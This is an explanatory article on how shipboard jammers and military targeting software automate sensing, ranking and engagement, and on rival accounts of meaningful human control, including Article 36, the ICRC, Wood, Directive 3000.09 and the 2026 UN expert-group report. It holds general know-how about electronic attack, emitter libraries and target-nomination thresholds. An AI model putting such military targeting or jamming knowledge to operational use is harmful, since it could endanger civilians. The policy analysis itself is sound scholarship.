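# Meaningful human control over automated electronic warfare and military decision-support systems

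## What is automated in electronic warfare and in military decision support?

Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum, such as radio waves, microwaves and infrared, to sense an opponent, disrupt its equipment and protect one's own. In military decision support, software gathers and sorts information and makes predictions or recommendations, and a person formally decides. Armed forces have automated large parts of both. A warship's jammer can pick out the radar of an incoming missile and transmit against it without waiting for an order, and a targeting system can give an officer a list of suggested targets that no human searched for.

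Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about weapons that choose their own targets. Many of them ask for a standard of *meaningful human control*, which roughly means that people can understand, direct and answer for what a system does, not merely approve it. Whether anyone has such control over a jammer or a targeting system depends heavily on which steps the machine performs and at which points a person can still change the result.

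### The three parts of electronic warfare

The U.S. Army divides electronic warfare into support, attack and protection, according to the Lieber Institute's *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The U.S. military now uses the term "electromagnetic warfare" in its doctrine, but much other writing keeps the older name.

In electronic support, receivers search for transmissions, locate their sources and identify the equipment that sent them, so that a crew learns of a threat early. Electronic attack covers jamming and deception. Haigh (2026) explains in *Cognitive RF Systems*, a webinar for aerospace engineers, that a radar jammer tries to confuse the echoes a radar receives from its own signal, while a radio jammer overpowers the transmission a radio is trying to receive. Spoofing is the deceptive kind of attack, such as broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals so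 that a receiver calculates the wrong position. Electronic protection keeps one's own equipment working despite such attacks, for example by using radios that hop between frequencies, or inertial navigation when satellite signals fail.

The word "attack" has a narrower meaning in the law of armed conflict than in electronic warfare. Legally, an attack is an act of violence, and the Lieber Institute article notes that lawyers generally do not count jamming as one, because its effects are temporary and destroy nothing. The legal rules on choosing targets therefore do not govern most jamming, although a looser duty to take care for civilians may. However, jamming intended to make aircraft collide would legally be an attack. So would destroying drones with high-energy lasers, and military doctrine also classes lasers used this way as electronic warfare.

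### The jammer case, step by step

A ship's jammer in automatic mode follows a sequence of steps that engineers worked out half a century ago. Raytheon's *Computer Program Performance Specification* (1977) describes the sequence in detail for an experimental airborne system the company designed for the U.S. Navy. Shipboard systems use different equipment but follow the same broad order.

Antennas covering 360 degrees first pick up radar pulses, and the electronics measure each pulse and encode the measurements as numbers. Many radars may be transmitting at once, so their pulses arrive mixed together, and the system then sorts them by source. On the AN/SLQ-32, the jamming and warning system that the U.S. Navy had put on about 400 ships by the early 1990s, a chain of similar pulses from the same bearing indicates one emitter, according to Dyess (1992) in *Operator Task Analysis of a Shipboard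 Electronic Warfare System*.

The software then compares each group of pulses with an *emitter library*, a set of stored signal descriptions that technicians load before the mission. This is harder than a simple lookup because one radar can switch between modes and so resemble several radars. Raytheon's program had separate routines for linking signals from different modes to a single emitter and for resolving ambiguous matches. The AN/SLQ-32 shows the operator a symbol for the matching type of radar, or a symbol for an unknown emitter if it finds no match.

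The fourth step is to rank the threats. The Raytheon program gave every emitter a "lethality", a measure of its threat to the mission's success, and sorted the emitters into a priority list. The fifth is to choose a response from a second stored library of jamming techniques and assign transmitters to emitters by priority, after which the system transmits.

When too many signals arrive for the processor to handle, the software makes the receiver less sensitive, in steps of 5 decibels up to a total of 40 decibels, which is a factor of 10,000 in power. The weaker signals then never enter the system, so they never reach the operator's display. The software therefore limits what a person can know about well before anyone has to approve a jamming assignment.

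The current American version of the ship's jammer is an upgrade called SEWIP Block III, which the destroyer USS Pinckney was the first ship to receive (Scott, 2023, *Electronic Attack is Back*). The most detailed description comes from Mike Meaney, then the vice president in charge of the program at Northrop Grumman, which makes the system. He told The War Zone (*This Is What The Navy's New Shipboard Electronic Warfare System Can Actually Do*) that it has sixteen antenna arrays, four for each quarter of the horizon, with two to receive and two to transmit. The receiving arrays find the direction of a threat, and the transmitting arrays aim a narrow beam at it. Because the electronics steer the beams in tiny fractions of a second, the ship can jam several threats at once. A separate system coordinates the jammer with the decoys the ship launches to lure missiles away.

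Despite the new hardware, the logic Meaney described is the same as before. The system looks up each threat in a library to find which technique to use against it, and a signal that is not in the library should go to the operator as an unknown. His account is a salesman's and does not prove that the system performs well, but there is little reason to doubt it on the basic architecture.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation

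How much of this chain runs without a person depends on the operating mode. The exact settings vary by system, but the usual distinction is between three modes. In manual mode, a person selects the emitter and the technique and starts the transmission. In semi-automatic mode, the machine prepares a response and a person releases it. In automatic mode, the machine transmits as soon as its stored conditions are met, and the operator can at most override it.

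Work at the manual end of the range is laborious. Dyess, a U.S. Army captain who studied AN/SLQ-32 operators for a master's thesis, charted what one of them did each time a new emitter appeared on the screen. The operator listened to the signal, looked at its waveform on an oscilloscope and measured it again on a separate analyser. If the readings disagreed with the library, he wrote the numbers down and searched printed reference books. The system had a few automatic functions, including identifying emitters and launching chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting strips), but most of the operators preferred to work by hand.

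Raytheon's engineers specified that the airborne design be "normally automatic", with an operator who could change the priority of an emitter or the technique assigned to it. One AN/SLQ-32 variant went further. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *U.S. Navy Electronic Warfare (Part 2)* (1979), its quick-reaction mode let the ship begin jamming a signal before the system had fully analysed it, which was useful against missiles that appeared suddenly at close range from a submarine or a boat hidden near the coast. The decoy launchers on the same ships fired either semi-automatically or under an operator's manual direction, so a crew could be using different modes for different defences at once.

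### What "cognitive" electronic warfare adds

Everything so far relies on people having described the threat in advance. *Cognitive* electronic warfare attempts to work without such descriptions. Haigh defines a cognitive system as one that understands and predicts the electromagnetic environment, makes goal-directed decisions, and learns from its own actions, and does all this fast enough to matter during the mission and with minimal human supervision.

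The third item separates a cognitive jammer from ordinary machine learning, which often uses a model that is trained beforehand and stays fixed in use. Haigh's example of a fixed model, in JED's *How AI is Rewriting the Rules of EW*, is the software that scans luggage at an airport. A cognitive jammer would compare the predicted effect of its jamming with the observed effect and adjust its next action. If a missile's radar stayed locked on to the ship despite the jamming, the system would try another technique and store the result for the next encounter.

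Learning of this kind has to work from very little data, because the crew may not survive their first encounter with an unfamiliar radar mode. In one method that Haigh describes, engineers train a large neural network before the mission to extract useful features from raw signals, then freeze it. Only a small final layer keeps learning during the mission, and it can adjust quickly on modest hardware.

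She also treats cognition as a matter of degree. Her scale runs from plain lookup, which covers the jammer case as described above, through systems that take account of the mission or adapt to changing conditions, to the fully cognitive system. Meaney made a similar distinction between helping operators identify unknown emitters, which was nearer and which he planned as a future addition to SEWIP, and inventing new jamming signals on the fly. He said the second was not ready to field. It was much harder because the ship must also find out in real time whether the new signal is working. In June 2026 Haigh was still presenting the fully cognitive system as a vision and advising engineers to approach it in small steps.

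Researchers disagree about whether anyone should field electronic warfare systems that keep learning after deployment. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a philosophical paper on terminology, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that a weapon that can alter its own program in real time almost certainly cannot pass the testing that lawful use requires. Haigh proposes testing the learning process instead of the finished model, because the model will change after deployment. A legal reviewer could fairly ask what such a test guarantees about any particular act of jamming.

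### The target case, step by step

Decision-support software can serve any level of command, up to the political leaders who decide whether to go to war. In targeting, which happens at a lower level, the software recommends targets to human reviewers.

First, drones send video, satellites send images, and other sensors and informants supply intercepted communications and written reports. Software then fuses this material, lining the items up by place and time and joining those that seem to concern the same vehicle, building or person. It can mistakenly merge two people into one record or count one vehicle twice.

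In the third step, a trained model detects and classifies objects. For example, it labels a shape in a video frame as a rocket launcher and gives it a score for how strongly the data fit that label. Items that score above a set threshold are added to a list of candidates, a step called nomination. The choice of threshold is more than a technical detail because it affects both how many launchers are missed and how many other vehicles are wrongly listed. Suppose an area holds 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers, and the model flags 90% of the launchers and 4% of the other vehicles. The list then contains 45 launchers and 38 other vehicles. A stricter threshold would remove many of the 38 but miss more launchers. Someone has to decide how to balance these errors, usually long before a reviewer opens the list.

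After nomination, the software ranks the candidates, for example by military importance or by how soon they are likely to move. A person then checks whether each candidate has been correctly identified, whether the law allows an attack, and what harm civilians might suffer. Finally, a commander decides whether to strike, decline, or wait for more information. In some forces, the reviewer and the commander may be the same officer.

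Some decision-support systems are broad platforms that merge many data feeds into one picture and run classifiers on it. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses. The American company Palantir supplies a comparable platform, MetaConstellation, in Ukraine, where forces also use Kropyva, a battlefield application developed in Ukraine. Other systems score people instead of objects, such as Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

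### Decision support, autonomous weapons and "the loop"

The target case ends with a human decision, but the jammer case can end without one. This difference distinguishes a decision-support system from an *autonomous weapon system*, which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as a weapon system that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. A decision-support system, however much it does, leaves the engagement to a person. The software may be identical. For example, a classifier that finds launchers in video is decision support when its output goes to an officer's screen, but part of an autonomous weapon when its output goes straight to a missile.

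Lundgren and Wood point out that the American definition is broad enough to include anti-radiation missiles (which home on radar transmissions), missile interceptors and even landmines, some of them decades old. British doctrine in 2017, by contrast, reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent. This standard was so high that the government could say it had no fully autonomous weapons, which Lundgren and Wood suspect was the purpose.

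An automatic jammer selects a target and acts on it, and Meaney calls his product a "non-kinetic weapon". Under the American wording, whether the jammer counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether one accepts that label. The definition that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 covers only *lethal* autonomous weapons, those capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, and ordinary jamming seems to fall outside it. The jammer is therefore a borderline case in law and in terminology, even though it is more automated than most targeting systems.

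The other common set of terms describes a person's position relative to a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot take an action until someone approves it, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but someone can override it. People are *off the loop* when nobody can intervene once the system is running. Manual and semi-automatic jamming keep the operator in the loop. Automatic jamming puts the operator on the loop only if an override can take effect in time, which may be difficult against a fast missile.

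These labels are less informative than they appear. Dyess found that the Navy wanted its operators to stay "in the loop." He wrote that this requirement ruled out a fully automatic system but left open how much the operator should do. A label also applies to only one action at a time. An officer who approves a strike is in the loop for the strike, but may have had no part in the fusion, the threshold or the ranking that put the target at the top of the list. The table below therefore covers each step separately.

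| Case | Step | What the machine does | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Receive | Detects and measures pulses; lowers its own sensitivity when overloaded | Decides when the system runs; fixes the overload rules beforehand |
| Jammer | Sort | Groups pulses by source | Checks a doubtful signal by ear or on a separate analyser |
| Jammer | Match | Compares each source with the emitter library; flags unknowns | Prepares the library before the mission; corrects an identification |
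| Jammer | Rank | Scores each emitter for the threat it poses and orders the list | Sets the scoring rules beforehand; overrides a priority |
| Jammer | Choose a response | Picks a stored technique and assigns a transmitter | Selects the operating mode; changes the technique |
| Jammer | Transmit | Aims the beam and jams | Starts it (manual), releases it (semi-automatic) or stops it if time allows (automatic) |
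| Target | Collect | Takes in video, images, intercepts and reports | Directs the sensors and sets priorities |
| Target | Fuse | Joins items that seem to concern the same object or person | Compares a joined record with the original sources |
| Target | Detect or classify | Labels objects or people and attaches a score | Chooses the training data; examines the image or report behind a label |
| Target | Nominate | Lists every item whose score passes the threshold | Sets the threshold; adds or removes candidates |
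| Target | Rank | Orders the candidates | Sets the criteria; reorders the list |
| Target | Review | Displays the candidate with supporting material | Checks identity, legality and expected civilian harm; asks for more evidence |
| Target | Decide | Records the decision and passes it on | Approves, rejects or postpones the strike |

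## What does meaningful human control mean?

A person can step in at many points in the jammer case and the target case, but the chance to step in does not guarantee control. An officer who approves every target on a list without looking at the evidence has the final say over each strike but very little influence on what the strikes hit. Campaigners began to speak of *meaningful* human control to rule out such approval. Soldiers, lawyers and philosophers have since adopted the phrase or replaced it with others, but they have not agreed on what it requires.

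### Why pressing a button is not enough

Wood (2026), in the philosophical paper *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group. In 2013 Moyes called on the UK government to define "meaningful human control over individual attacks". His group's policy paper laid down three requirements, which Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, summarise:

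- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, the reasons for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
- **Action.** A human operator must do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

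Requiring a positive action accomplishes little on its own. A person could sit in a room and fire a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon is being fired at or why. Horowitz and Scharre use this example to show what the word "meaningful" excludes. The philosopher Peter Asaro had used it before them, and Article 36 presented a similar one to UN delegates in 2014. The person in the example lacks information, so the dispute soon turned to how much information is enough.

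The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, proposed a demanding standard in 2014. It expected a commander to know everything relevant about the target area, which it called "full contextual and situational awareness", and to be able to respond to any changes there after the attack was planned. The commander also had to think actively about the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to call it off quickly. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, replied that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. A standard that hardly any weapon in history meets cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

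Their own method was to look at weapons that people already accept and ask what control the users have. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has perhaps a few seconds to decide. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre think it obvious that the pilot still controls the shot, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether firing is lawful. From this and similar cases they derive three components of meaningful human control:

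1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

This is stricter than Article 36's list because it adds the third component, but looser because nobody has to start each attack by hand. A "decision about the use of weapons" can be the decision to switch a system on. Horowitz and Scharre had in mind automatic defences that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when a person would be too slow. By their count, at least 30 countries had such defences. People control them by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate the system, and watching it in case they need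 to turn it off.

The method is sensible, but it favours established weapons. If a weapon's long and uncontroversial use counts as evidence that people control it, the weapon can hardly fail the test, even if its crews supervise it badly. Horowitz and Scharre also left open whether meaningful control is a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war or a separate legal rule, so that a weapon without it would be illegal even if it satisfied every other rule. People disagree about this, and the question has since become important in the UN talks.

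### Must the machine respond to reasons?

Five years after Moyes's paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of meaningful human control. They based their own theory on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility, which holds that a person guides an action if the mechanism that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines, and Wood quotes and discusses both at length.

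The *tracking* condition requires a system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons include facts, such as that the object ahead is a tank, and value judgments. The *tracing* condition requires that people be able to trace what the system does to "a proper moral understanding on the part of one or more relevant human persons". Roughly, at least one person involved must understand what the system can do and what is morally at stake in using it.

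Neither condition requires human approval. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on approves every shot but fails the tracing condition, because they understand nothing about the shots. A system could in principle meet both conditions with nobody watching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless argued that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt flexibly enough to the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

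Wood thinks that requiring a system to track reasons asks too much, and he uses a thermostat as a counterexample. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, but a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and could become ill in a cold room. Wood then has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. He next supposes that the thermostat learns how warm he feels and cools the room when he wears a thick sweater, and that he can change its settings only early in the morning. He argues that he still controls it. If he forgets about his colleague, he has failed in his obligations but has not lost control of the thermostat. He adds that no rule of international law requires a weapon to track reasons.

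The example counts against the tracking condition if the condition applies to the device alone, but less so if it applies to the device and its owner together. On most days the owner can turn the dial when he expects a sick visitor, so together they respond to this reason for changing the temperature, even though the thermostat alone does not. If he can change the setting only in the morning, they stop responding to such reasons for the rest of the day. Either he lacks control during those hours, or he exercised all the control he needed in the morning and accepted the risk of something unexpected. The same two interpretations are possible for any weapon that people cannot recall.

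### Control set in advance

Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can influence once it is running, if they limited it well enough beforehand. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits restrict when and where people use the weapon and which objects its software may select.

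Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks still are. They can also require several sensors to agree before it fires, raise the confidence threshold, or load a list of markings it must never attack. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people define the weapon's rules, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people need to be in the policy loop but can be absent from the firing loop.

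Wood therefore distinguishes two relations between a person and a machine. A *will-extending* system carries out something that a person has already decided to do. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and sends a weapon that can do so, it hits each vehicle because of the soldier's decision. With a *will-offloading* system, the person hands the decision to the machine. Wood's leading example is decision-support software, because its recommendation arrives before the person has formed a view and people tend to defer to it. He concludes that people may fail to control a targeting system even when they approve its every recommendation, while they may control an autonomous weapon that they cannot recall. This reverses the usual ranking of the two technologies.

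Wood attaches conditions to this. Users must understand the system well enough to foresee what it will do and to narrow the possible outcomes. He assumes that they act in good faith and limit each use to a small area and a short time. He also excludes weapons that learn during a mission, because users could no longer rely on the limits they had set.

Wood's argument has two weaknesses. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it but exercises that control negligently and criminally. Later, he says that competence is essential and that a machine extends a person's will only if the person knows how to use it properly. If competence isn't required, the word "meaningful" excludes very little. Requiring it makes the concept more useful, but control then depends on facts about the user that are hard to check in wartime. The comparison with decision support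 is also uneven, because it sets a conscientious planner of autonomous attacks against a reviewer who defers to the system's output. A planner could just as easily accept default settings without thought, and a reviewer could examine the evidence first. Wood concedes that some decision-support systems improve people's judgment, and he describes his distinction as only a first look.

Campaigners have also objected to relying on limits set in advance. In 2016 Human Rights Watch wrote that people "should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Wood calls such a requirement a "ban in disguise", arguing that it would forbid the missile defences that many countries already use, and perhaps munitions that scatter several warheads over an area. He also points out that an "attack" in the law of war can be a larger operation with many separate strikes, so control over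 an attack need not mean control over every shot.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, combines limits set in advance with supervision. Since 2021 it has said that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of operation, and the situations of use. It also says people must be able to supervise these weapons and to intervene or switch them off in time. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) again asked for a ban on targeting people directly. It also asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a bridge or a house that has become a military target only through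 its use.

Wood describes many of these limits too, but he leaves most of them to the judgment of the people who use the weapon, while the ICRC wants them in a treaty. They also disagree about supervision, which Wood thinks good planning can replace. The ICRC's position is safer when conditions change after launch, and Wood's is easier to reconcile with weapons that act in seconds.

### From control to command

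Some researchers would rather drop the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions. The operator need not steer the system, but must have enough awareness, room to decide and ability to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of autonomy, because a fast, independent machine loses its speed when it has to wait for a supervisor. Close supervision also needs a steady, high-capacity radio link, which opponents try to jam.

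Their alternative comes from *mission command*, the philosophy that most Western armed forces profess. A commander states an operation's purpose, general method and desired result, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would treat a machine in a similar way, giving it authority to act within the commander's intent. S. Kate Devitt had already introduced the term in 2023 for directives, modelled on those patients write about their future medical care, in which people say beforehand what a system may do in a range of scenarios.

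How new this is depends on how control is defined. Hepworth and colleagues define it as continuing supervision, which Wood does not require, so much of what they call command would count as control on his account. Their substantive disagreement is about whether machines can exercise discretion. Wood insists that machines only execute processes and do not decide anything, whereas Hepworth and colleagues describe them as active team members that can show "disciplined initiative".

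The analogy with human subordinates has an important weakness. Mission command relies on mutual trust, which the paper's comparison of military doctrines marks as not applicable to machines. The comparison gives a "Yes and No" to shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and initiative. A lieutenant who receives a vague order can ask what it means, or refuse an order that has become criminal. A commander cannot count on a machine to do either, and so would have to write the intent as explicit limits, which makes the proposal close to control set in advance.

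### The American wording

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that includes neither "meaningful" nor "control". To that end, the system must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them clear feedback about its status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to Horowitz and Scharre's summary, the 2012 version also called for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, limits on operating time, and protection against tampering.

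A commander can exercise "judgment" once, when deciding to activate a weapon, whereas "control" suggests a lasting ability to affect what the weapon does. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, so the required level can differ from weapon to weapon. The wording fits Horowitz and Scharre's three components and Wood's account, but a commander could satisfy it without meeting Article 36's demand for a human action in every attack.

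American policy is changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the official described the present and the doctrine a possible future, but the doctrine anticipates a smaller human role.

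Bloomberg also reported that a presidential memorandum issued in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured a modest update of the definitions. The deadline fell in September, but as of December 2026 it is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised Directive 3000.09. A November 2026 draft by Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 version, which is weak evidence that nothing had replaced it.

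### The wording at the United Nations

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that some states came to find the older phrase too political. The new phrase keeps "control" and adds "judgement", the American term, while "context-appropriate" allows the requirement to vary with the weapon and the situation.

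The phrase appeared in the *Rolling Text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that in January 2026 the chair moved it from the section on existing humanitarian law to the section on obligations specific to these weapons. This was a small step towards treating human control as a separate rule. Horowitz and Scharre had left open whether it should be one.

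The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to diplomats the following week at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to the meeting's automatic transcript, he said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. Neither his summary nor the other delegates' statements include the qualifier "context-appropriate".

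The group made large cuts to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, to the design and development of weapons, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had defended these last four in August as part of what gives the ban on indiscriminate weapons practical effect. Wood had noted that they were the part of an earlier draft closest to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory. Part of the idea survives, since the chair said that people must be able to understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

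Turkey, Russia and Austria all accepted the report, but they interpret the wording that remains in very different ways. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and regretted the fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute.

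The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations at once, according to an Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Most of the world's military powers have accepted a text, but no treaty obliges them to follow it and they disagree on what it means.

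### The jammer case under each account

Suppose a captain expects a missile attack and switches the ship's jammer to automatic. Technicians ashore loaded its emitter library before the voyage. When a missile appears, the jammer matches the missile's radar to an entry in the library and starts to transmit. An operator who is watching can stop the transmission but probably cannot prevent it from starting. Lawyers generally do not regard jamming as an attack, so the comparison has to treat each transmission as though it were one.

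| Account | Does anyone have meaningful control? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably not | Nobody acts, or knows the reason for the choice of target, before each transmission |
| Committee for Robot Arms Control | No | Nobody has time to deliberate, although the operator can stop the jamming |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, with a tested system and a trained crew | The captain makes an informed decision to activate it |
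| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Unclear | Whether the crew's reasons count as well as the machine's responses, and who understands the system |
| ICRC | Partly | A missile is a military object, but the supervision may come too late |
| Wood | Yes, if the captain knows the system's limits | Rules for where, when and against what it transmits |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Command, yes; control, doubtful | The machine stays within the captain's intent |
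| Directive 3000.09 | Probably | Trained operators understand it and can switch it off; some electronic attack faces lighter review |
| UN expert group | Outside the text | The definition covers only lethal systems |

Much of the disagreement comes from where each account places the human decision. If the captain's order to switch to automatic counts as starting the attack, the jammer meets Article 36's requirement of a positive action. It may still fail the information requirement, because the captain gives the order before any particular missile has appeared and so cannot know why the system will select it. Horowitz and Scharre require only enough information to judge whether the use is lawful, which is little for a ship under missile attack in open water.

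The case is harder if the ship is near a busy strait, where a merchant vessel's navigation radar resembles an entry in the library and the jammer transmits against it in fog. The jammer has no access to the reason for holding back, so it fails the tracking condition if that condition applies to the machine alone. On Wood's stricter version, a captain who knew that the library could confuse the two radars and restricted automatic mode for that reason had control even if an error still occurred, while a captain who was unaware of the problem did not. The ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature would rule out the merchant vessel as a target in principle, but it would help in practice only if the crew kept the jammer out of automatic mode in such waters.

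The tracing condition raises a different problem. The technicians who wrote the library understand which signals it may confuse but do not know where the ship will be, while the captain knows where the ship is but may never have seen the library. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the understanding to belong to "one or more" people, so the jammer easily meets the condition if the technicians' and captain's combined understanding is enough. But then nobody on board may be able to tell that this library is dangerous in this strait. It seems more reasonable to require that the technicians' warnings reach someone who can still change the operating mode.

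Wood and Hepworth and colleagues agree about ordinary jammers but differ about a cognitive jammer, which would learn new techniques during a mission. Wood excludes machines that learn in the field, so the limits the captain set earlier would no longer be enough for control. Hepworth and colleagues could accept the cognitive jammer if the captain set the aim, such as protecting the ship without transmitting on distress frequencies, and let the machine choose the technique. The captain would then be relying on the machine to stay within those bounds while it changed its own behaviour, which an order alone cannot guarantee.

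## How does representing a situation differ from assisting with a task?

A captain who suspects that the jammer has mistaken a merchant ship for a missile can check the threat display, but it uses the same emitter library as the jammer. If the library confuses the two radars, the display will show the same error. A lookout with binoculars might settle the question in seconds. The lookout therefore greatly increases what the captain can control, even though the jammer is unchanged.

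A system *assists* with a task when the operator also has a view of the situation that does not depend on the system, and so has another way to find out if the system is wrong. It *represents* the situation when it produces the view the operator works from, which leaves the operator without that independent check.

### Applying the test

Whether a system assists with a task or represents the situation depends on whether operators can check for the kind of error it makes. When the AN/SLQ-32 matched a signal to the wrong radar, operators could check the signal by ear and on separate instruments, so the system assisted them with identification. Detection could be harder to check. When Raytheon's airborne design was overloaded, it shut out weak signals and left operators nothing to examine, so it represented the situation as to which emitters were present.

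Whether a system assists with a task or represents a situation also depends on how much time its operators have. Nobody has time to consult a printed reference book about a missile that has just appeared at close range, so a system that assists on a quiet patrol may represent the situation during an attack. The two words therefore describe how people use a system in given conditions, and a manufacturer cannot settle which one applies in the specification.

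One product can both represent a situation and assist with a task. A threat display shows which emitters are nearby and may also propose a jamming technique for each. Experienced operators can judge the proposal from what they know about the radar, so the display assists them in choosing a response. But they cannot sense radio waves, so they often have only the display to tell them which emitters are there. The target case is similar. A reviewer who sees the video frame behind the label "rocket launcher" can look at the vehicle and disagree, but has little reason to suspect that the software has merged two people into one if the fused record is all they see.

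In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) notes that armed forces can use decision support to describe (collecting and presenting data), to predict, or to prescribe a course of action. Description can supply an officer's whole view of events, even though it sounds the most modest of the three. Bode adds that the outputs lack the context people usually need to understand how others behave. For example, a map of a suspect's movements between houses at night does not show that he is a doctor.

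### Four stages of automation

Engineers often describe automation with a four-stage model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In the jammer case, receiving pulses is the first stage; sorting, matching and ranking are the second; picking a technique is the third; and transmitting is the fourth. The target case follows the same order, although nomination is hard to place. A list of detected rocket launchers is an analysis, but labelling it "candidate targets" also suggests what to do.

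Engineers can automate each stage to a different degree. A well-known scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine deciding and acting alone. At level 4, the machine suggests an option and the person decides whether to take it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that one system can operate at several levels, for example by carrying out a user's chosen action without help while only suggesting what the results might mean. Similarly, a jammer in semi-automatic mode sorts pulses by itself but waits for a person to release the transmission.

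The first two stages correspond only roughly to representing, and the last two to assisting, because the stages classify what the machine does, while the test concerns what the person can still find out. *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter* (Hew, 2017), a report for the Australian defence department, describes a radar warning receiver on a single-seat aircraft. The receiver measures radio energy, infers from a pattern that a radar is present, and alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. Judged by stages, this is modest automation, because the pilot makes every decision. But the pilot may have no other sign that the radar exists, in which case the receiver represents the threat completely.

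The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. A car that tells its driver to brake has reached the third stage, but it only assists, because in daylight the driver can see the road and judge the advice. Some recommendations fit neither half of the scheme, because a bare recommendation also represents the situation without showing it. An operator who is told "Jam now" and sees nothing else can follow the advice only by accepting that there is something worth jamming.

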